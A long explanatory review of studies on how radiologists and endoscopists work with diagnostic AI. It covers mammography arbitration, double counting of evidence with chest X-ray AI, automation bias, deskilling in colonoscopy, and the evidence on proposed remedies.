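Warren and colleagues tested how arbitration changes the results when Google's AI replaces the second reader. They took the records of 50,000 women aged 50 to 70, mostly screened in 2016, and excluded about 9%, nearly all because the AI could not process their images. For example, it cannot read mammograms of women with implants or sets that do not contain exactly four images. For the remaining 45,602 women, they compared the decisions of the two original readers with those of the first reader and the AI.

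Pairs of readers then arbitrated wherever the centre's rules required it. The 22 readers, who had 13.5 years of experience on average, made 8,732 arbitration decisions, none of which affected a patient. The pairs looked at the new mammogram and any earlier one before they saw the original opinions. The AI's opinion consisted of boxes around suspicious areas, without a score. The table shows the share of cancers flagged before and after arbitration, counting every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

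| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

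Before arbitration, one reader and the AI flagged 70 more cancers than two readers did. After arbitration, they flagged only nine more, 356 to 347, a difference that could be due to chance. Arbitration also removed the AI's main disadvantage, its false alarms. With one reader and the AI, these fell from about 5,300 to about 1,440, slightly fewer than the 1,570 left with two readers.

An AI could therefore replace the second reader at these centres without making the results worse, but it would not find cancers earlier. In the larger British study, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, so human oversight probably raises specificity but lowers sensitivity somewhat.

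Replacing the second reader with the AI reduces the number of readings by 46%, slightly less than half because women whose images the AI can't process still need two readers. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would save 40% of reading time overall if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On that assumption, the saving appears closer to a third, based on their own counts of readings and arbitrations.

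### Were the dismissed alarms mistakes?

The arbitrators overruled the AI for 93 women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months. They also overruled it for 2,307 women without cancer, so they made about 25 correct overrulings for each wrong one.

Thirteen of the 93 cancers are the clearest mistakes, because the screening programme had found them on the same mammograms. But arbitrators dismissed about as many of the cancers found at the original screen when both readers were human (26) as when one was an AI (24).

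The other 80 are harder to judge. Doctors diagnosed 28 of them between screens and 52 at the next screen, about three years later. The AI was right that these women would turn out to have cancer, but it had not always marked the cancer itself. Experts had recorded the location of the tumour, or the place where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
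| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only other areas | 36 |

In those 36 cases, an arbitrator who judged the marked area harmless may well have been right about that area. Even a correctly placed box doesn't prove that a tumour was visible, because the experts who recorded the locations knew where the cancer had later appeared.

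In the human-AI arrangement, the arbitrators showed no sign of being able to tell cancers found later from false alarms, although the numbers are small enough to hide a modest ability. After arbitration, 27% of the flagged women with interval cancers were still on the recall list, as were 24% of those whose cancers appeared at the next screen and 27% of those without cancer. The pattern was the same with two human readers, where the figures were 38%, 43% and 40%. By contrast, 93% of the flagged cancers that the programme had originally found stayed on the list in both arrangements.

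Most of the 80 dismissals were therefore probably reasonable, given what a skilled reader could see at the time. Distrust of the AI may explain some of the rest. The arbitrators said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with AI. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve readers complained that it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 that it was unreliable when a patient had earlier mammograms, which it doesn't use.

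The AI's other marks may also have made its correct ones less convincing. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how confident the AI is in each box, what kind of abnormality it has found, and how past cases turned out. If the arbitrators had accepted the AI's alarm in all 48 cases where it had marked a cancer correctly, and changed nothing else, sensitivity would have risen from 49% to 56%. Better explanations could have achieved at most this gain for these women, assuming no extra false alarms.

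Women whose AI alarm the arbitrators overruled still had a higher risk of cancer than average. About one in 26 of them had cancer or developed it within 39 months, compared with one in 63 of all the women in the study. Among other options, Warren and colleagues mention offering certain groups an earlier screen or a different kind of scan, which would give services a middle option between recalling a woman immediately and waiting three years.

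In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study, the decisions affected real patients. The consensus discussion led to a recall for 4.6% of the examinations flagged by the AI alone, 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone, and 57.2% of those flagged by two radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that among the women recalled, cancer was more common when the AI had flagged the mammogram than when a radiologist had. This suggests that the radiologists wanted stronger evidence before accepting an alarm from the AI. A low recall rate for AI alarms makes sense if more of them are false. Whether the radiologists wanted too much evidence depends on how many of the women they did not recall later developed cancer.

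### An experiment with chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows why trying to fix under-reliance by persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, which included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results.

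The AI was CheXpert, a research system from 2019 that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists also gave probabilities, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some of them read the same X-rays with and without AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

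The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions did influence them, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

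Seeing the AI's prediction had no effect on average because gains and losses cancelled out. It made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a probability close to zero and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. It also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure, and less accurate if they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Under-reliance can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray.

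### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a hazy patch on 160 of the X-rays, and half of those patients have pneumonia. The AI gives every patient a probability of 67%, 30% or 0%, and each is right on average.

| AI's probability | Radiologist sees a patch | Radiologist sees no patch |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 60 patients, 40 with pneumonia | None |
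| 30% | 100 patients, 40 with pneumonia | 100 patients, 20 with pneumonia |
| 0% | None | 740 patients, none with pneumonia |

A radiologist who sees a patch should start with a 50% estimate that the patient has pneumonia. If the AI then estimates 30%, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 40%, because 40 of the 100 patients with both a patch and an AI estimate of 30% have pneumonia.

A radiologist who treats the AI's opinion as independent will instead raise their estimate. The AI assigns a 30% probability of pneumonia to 60 of the 100 patients who have it (60%) and to 140 of the 900 who don't (15.6%). That output is 3.9 times as common among patients with pneumonia, so it looks like evidence of pneumonia. Multiplying the radiologist's starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3.9 gives 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 79%.

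A radiologist who has already taken the patch into account would be wrong to treat the AI's 30% as evidence for pneumonia. Although 30% is high for an average patient, it is low for a patient with a patch. Among patients with a patch, the AI gives 30% to half of those with pneumonia and to three-quarters of those without it, so that result should slightly reassure the radiologist.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each opinion, using this model:

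log odds with AI = *d* × log odds without AI + *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output

The likelihood ratio is the 3.9 in the example. An ideal reasoner would give both opinions a weight of 1 and use the ratio for patients whose X-rays look similar, which is 0.67 here. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers used the ratio for patients in general, with a weight of 0.88 on the radiologist's opinion and 0.26 on the AI's. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would raise their estimate from 50% to 59%.

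In this case, under-reliance limits the error. If the radiologist gave the AI full weight but still double counted, the estimate would rise from 59% to 79%, further from the correct 40%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent moves the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, as it does here. Radiologists became less accurate with AI in those readings.

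Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a very low probability of a finding. The data therefore don't support another possible explanation, that radiologists fear being sued for a missed finding and so raise their probabilities when the AI's is higher but never reduce them.

Double counting may also help explain why the patient's history was more useful than the AI. A persistent cough, for example, is new information, whereas the radiologist can already see much of what the AI detects. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists used the AI, most cases are best sent to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

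That calculation may not hold for today's systems. CheXpert is an old model, and the radiologists had only a short introduction to it, with 50 example cases, and no feedback on their answers. The answers counted as correct were also expert opinions and may have been wrong. But even with a better AI, radiologists could count the same evidence twice, because both would be using the same X-ray.

### Which radiologists gain?

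About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment did better with AI on the two main findings. A hospital might want to give the AI only to the radiologists it would help, but those radiologists are hard to identify. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

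Radiologists' accuracy without AI also did not clearly predict how much they benefited from it, although a simpler analysis would have suggested that weaker radiologists gained more. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, but one happens to do badly on the cases read without AI. That radiologist looks weaker but will probably do better on the next reading, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. The improvement then looks like a benefit of AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, the clear relationship disappeared.

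The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. When the prediction was within 20 percentage points of the experts' answer, seeing it reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, seeing it increased their average error by almost 17 points.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and turned each probability into a yes or no. The radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error per 190 judgments. These percentages are high partly because most of the 15 findings were rare, so "no" was usually the right answer. Some of the small gain may come from a second look at the X-rays, because 35 of the radiologists always read each one without AI first.

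Martin also considered how well the radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a better match gained more from AI. This makes sense, because people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice. When the match was equally good, the less accurate radiologists gained more.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The differences in gain were around half a percentage point, and neither relationship was statistically significant when Martin looked at a group of 140 radiologists meant to match the one in the 2024 study. A hospital that wants to know which of its radiologists an AI helps would still have to test them with and without it.

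### When radiologists stop overruling the AI

Radiologists may also change how they use an AI as they get to know it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, from eight sites of a large American health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced an AI between 2019 and 2022. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

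In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alarms. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly stable. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right, or that they had stopped checking its alarms properly. Two invented hospitals, each with 100 alarms a year, show why the rejection rate can't settle the question:

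| | Real clots | False alarms | Rejected in year one | Rejected in year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 88 | 12 | All 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | All 12 false alarms |
| Hospital B | 70 | 30 | All 30 false alarms | 12 of the false alarms |

At both hospitals, radiologists' rejections of the AI fall from 30% to 12%. Radiologists at Hospital A learn to trust the AI and go from 18 errors to none, while those at Hospital B start to defer to it and go from none to 18. The rate of agreement with the AI alone would not distinguish the two hospitals.

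Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues took the diagnoses from the radiologists' reports and had no independent record of which patients had a clot. They mention both explanations, and also suggest that radiologists may have felt pressure to agree with the AI because of the legal risk of missing a clot it had flagged.

The study's other figures don't settle the question either. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans, so a drop in rejections from 30% to 12% would by itself add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. But the monthly diagnosis rate ranged from 7% to 14%, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so an increase of that size could easily go unnoticed. Death rates stayed about the same, but they depend on much more than the reading of one scan.

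Some patients were scanned again within 30 days of a scan on which the radiologist had rejected the AI's alarm. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These percentages are based on only about 26 patients. A clot on the second scan could also have formed after the first scan, and doctors are more likely to rescan patients who are still unwell.

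Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alarms and others almost none. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alarm. Those who did so for about a quarter of alarms agreed with the AI most, 91% of the time. Those who rarely did so and those who did so most often both agreed 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely moved the cursor over the image were ignoring the alarms and those who did so most often were checking them closely, although a cursor is only a rough guide to what someone is looking at.

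A hospital could distinguish learning from deference by having experts reread a random sample of each year's accepted and rejected alarms, without knowing what the AI or the original radiologist had decided. The share of real clots that radiologists rejected would fall if they were learning, and the share of false alarms they accepted would rise if they were deferring. Both could happen at once, and the hospital would then have to weigh the extra clots treated against the patients given unnecessary blood thinners.

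## Do people catch the AI's mistakes, and do they keep the skill to do so?

Hospital records rarely show whether radiologists catch an AI's mistakes, because nobody has independently recorded which outputs were wrong. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they know the right answers. An AI can mislead people by raising a false alarm that they accept, or by failing to mark a cancer, so that they relax and miss it too. Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against misses.

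### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which a higher category means a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

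| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the average inexperienced radiologist rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the average very experienced radiologist rated five or six correctly.

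These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions, 30% of those in the main set were wrong, and the opening run of correct ones gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated incorrectly anyway. And a wrong category does not always matter to the woman, since categories 1 and 2 both mean the radiologist sees no sign of cancer.

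In a smaller experiment, researchers introduced plausible errors by changing 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that the six radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases and that the least experienced were the most susceptible.

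A colleague's wrong advice may mislead people as easily as an AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reader who can see the first reader's decision, as in MASAI's comparison group, may therefore be misled in the same way.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a commercial AI for detecting aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI had marked at least one harmless spot on half of the scans. The table shows how the radiologists judged those spots, with three radiologists and 30 judgments per level.

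| Experience | Certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | Certain, with AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, without AI | Recommended one, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The AI's false alarms strongly influenced the inexperienced radiologists and had no effect on the very experienced ones. But the inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance. If they had been taught to distrust the AI, they might have missed some of the aneurysms it helped them find.

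A false alarm can also lead to an unnecessary scan without convincing the radiologist. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a deliberately poor AI with 40 radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) and 54 students, who looked at X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, no better than a program that called every X-ray normal. Its feedback generally made participants more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong, and it did not help students with X-rays that showed an injury. Participants trusted the AI less by the end, although each saw only three examinations.

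### The right category and the wrong treatment

Wrong AI advice can affect what a doctor does next as well as the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read 15 written breast scan descriptions produced with ChatGPT. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were misleading. The trainees chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening.

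| | Sound estimate | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees, right category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage trainees, right next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees, right category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced trainees, right next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Across all trainees, misleading estimates clearly reduced the share of correct next steps, from 84% to 67%. The share of correct categories also fell, from 73% to 62%, but that drop could be due to chance. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees can describe a lesion correctly and still make the wrong decision about the patient. That explains only part of the effect, because early-stage trainees also chose worse categories.

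The most dangerous errors involved cancers that the AI rated as low risk. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step for 23 of 25 cancers with a sound estimate and 12 of 25 with a misleading one. Advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed their decisions. They may have spotted the misleading estimates easily because these differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. The study's participants did not look at any scans.

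### When the AI shows nothing

A mammography AI usually gives false reassurance by leaving a cancer unmarked. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial AI, while a camera tracked their eyes. Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of these.

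The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

The AI's false alarms did no such harm. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The AI marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so readers may sometimes have found a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which the AI's marks scored only 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and two did with AI.

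The readers flagged fewer mammograms in both sets when they used AI. They may have become more reluctant to recall women in general, and may also have searched less carefully when the AI marked nothing.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the missed cancers to a narrower visual search. But on mammograms with cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found before. They may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. A narrower search can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists with AI looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast,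 and their AUC improved.

A Swedish experiment also found that AI made radiologists flag fewer mammograms as suspicious. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists carry out double reading and consensus on 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first without AI and then with Lunit's system. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed in the first reading, but missed 39 they had found. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

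After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists withdrew a suspicion 168 times and raised a new one only six times. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. The high number of cancers in the test had probably made the radiologists quick to suspect cancer, and the AI, whose threshold suited ordinary screening, led them to withdraw suspicions. In ordinary screening, radiologists are much more cautious about raising suspicions, so they have fewer to withdraw.

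The overall effect on cancer detection depends on how often the AI misses a cancer:

change in sensitivity = *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*

Here *s* is the AI's sensitivity, *g* is how much better people do on cancers that the AI flags, and *l* is how much worse they do on cancers that it misses. In the German third-reader study, the AI's sensitivity was 88.7%. If readers did 32 percentage points worse on the cancers it missed, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, they would miss about 3.6 more of every 100 cancers. To make up for this, they would need to do at least 4.1 points better on the cancers it flagged. With an AI that missed 35% of cancers, as in the experiment's test set, they would need to do 17 points better.

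In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, so the gains probably outweighed any cancers they missed because the AI hadn't marked them. But the total can't show whether they missed any for that reason.

### A drop in detection in Poland

People who rely on an AI for long enough may also get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In randomised trials, this has raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

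Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced, excluding the first 100 at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

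| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods, and other things besides AI changed between them.

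Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap.

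Some of the fall could also be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The detection rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it had been highest, at 39.7%, and by less at the two centres where it had been lowest.

The results on days with AI also raise doubts about deskilling. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before the centres introduced it, although this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower detection on days with and without AI, and the AI would then recover part of the loss on the days it was used. That explanation fits the figures at least as well as deskilling does.

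### What happened when doctors stopped using AI

Even if AI caused the drop, the Polish doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days, so they may have concentrated less when working without it. A better test is to take the AI away completely.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies in Norway. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

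| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding ratio in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval. But the studies counted different kinds of growths, so the ratios are not strictly comparable.

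The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling. AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of nearly a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

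Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years, though experience may have helped there too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), training with AI even appeared to help doctors learn. Those who had trained with it did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

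Years of use might weaken people's skills more than the months covered by most of this research. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had relied on non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. There is little comparable evidence so far on people who read medical images.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

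Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The evidence for remedies against automation bias is also limited. To test a remedy convincingly, researchers would need to compare people with and without it on the same AI errors, and check that the remedy didn't also make people reject good advice.

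Pesapane advises trainees to form an opinion before they open the AI's output. This should help them find cancers that the AI misses, because they search before a lack of AI flags can make them less careful. It gives less protection once they have seen the output. In the study of colorectal lesions, endoscopists recorded their own diagnosis first but still switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one 540 times.

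*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainees changed their first reading. Some changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Reading the images before seeing the AI's result also takes time. In the Swedish experiment, double reading took an average of 21 seconds per examination without AI and 13 seconds with AI visible from the start. A separate first reading would probably eliminate that saving.

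**Showing how reliable the AI is.** Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. A general warning that an AI is wrong on 10% of images also doesn't help the reader find those images, because the warning is the same for every image.

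**Training people about AI.** Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat. Specialist training may work better, since the trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation resisted bad advice. But those trainees were also more senior, and 14 years of experience did not protect the English readers from the AI's misses.

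**Regular reading without AI.** After their centres introduced AI, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those procedures. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice without it was not enough to prevent it. Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well clinicians work without AI, which would at least reveal a decline, but notes that researchers still need to test whether such checks are useful.

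A screening programme could plant known cancers that the AI has missed in the normal workload and tell readers afterwards whether they found them. The closest evidence comes from Wolfe's laboratory search experiments, which did not involve AI. In those experiments, giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Planted cases would be useful for measurement even if they didn't improve anyone's reading. In the German third-reader study, the AI missed 13 known cancers among 15,356 women, or fewer than one per 1,000. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about four such cancers, too few to show whether the radiologist was catching them. With 20 planted cases, a reader who catches 71% of the AI's misses would find about 14, and one who catches 39% would find about eight, a difference that is usually large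 enough to tell the two readers apart.

A programme can also change the AI so that it leaves fewer cancers unmarked. Taib and colleagues recommend giving priority to reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but also produce more marks. In their experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. If there are too many marks, readers may also start to dismiss the correct ones, as they did with CAD.

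## Does AI help in colonoscopy and in reading other scans?

More than 40 randomised trials have tested AI in colonoscopy, far more than in breast screening. The colonoscopy trials show that AI helps doctors find more polyps, the small growths from which most bowel cancers develop. They don't show whether it prevents cancer, and medical bodies that looked at the same evidence have given conflicting advice.

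### What the software can see

The doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the wall. During the withdrawal, AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The doctor decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it. In *The AI in the room*, published by the British surgeons' association ASGBI, a surgeon recalls feeling irritated when the software first flagged a flat lesion the surgeon had just passed over.

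A doctor can miss a polyp by overlooking it on the screen, or because it stays out of view behind a fold or under leftover stool. The software can help only with polyps that appear on the screen. If half of missed polyps never come into view, even perfect software would prevent at most half of the misses.

The AI can't carry out a colonoscopy, so nobody can measure how well it would do alone. The trials compare doctors using AI with doctors without it. They can show that AI makes doctors more accurate, but not that doctors with AI do better than AI alone, which strict complementarity also requires.

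### What the trials found

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the pooled results of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth of each kind. Advanced growths are those most likely to become cancer, usually because they are large or look more abnormal under a microscope.

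| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Harmless polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |

For every 100 patients, doctors using AI found adenomas in eight more people and harmless polyps in five more, but advanced growths in only about one more. That last increase was barely statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy rose from 0.12 to 0.13, which could be due to chance.

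The adenoma detection rate counts a patient only once, so it doesn't show whether the doctor found one adenoma and missed three others. Six smaller trials measured misses more directly by giving each patient two colonoscopies, one after the other. Adenomas found only in the second examination counted as missed in the first. By this measure, doctors missed 35% of adenomas without AI and 16% with it. The true miss rates must be higher, because both examinations miss some polyps.

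The two kinds of trial gave similar results. Finding 84% of adenomas instead of 65% means finding 29% more of them. In the trials with one colonoscopy per patient, the average number of adenomas found rose by about a third, from 0.65 to 0.87.

Different products seem to have broadly similar effects. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials and found that the three products with the best evidence raised the adenoma detection rate by 15% to 26%. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) analysed each product separately in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* and found no significant increase in advanced adenomas detected for any product. But splitting the trials by product leaves fewer patients in each analysis, so a small increase would be easy to miss.

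Downes and colleagues also point out that none of the trials was blinded. The doctors knew when the AI was on and that researchers were counting the polyps they found, so some may have inspected the bowel more carefully with AI than they would on an ordinary day.

### Smaller gains in everyday use

The adenoma detection rate did not rise when Stanford's largest outpatient colonoscopy unit tried AI for three months in 2022. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, compared 619 colonoscopies from this period with 619 earlier ones by the same 24 doctors. The rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% before.

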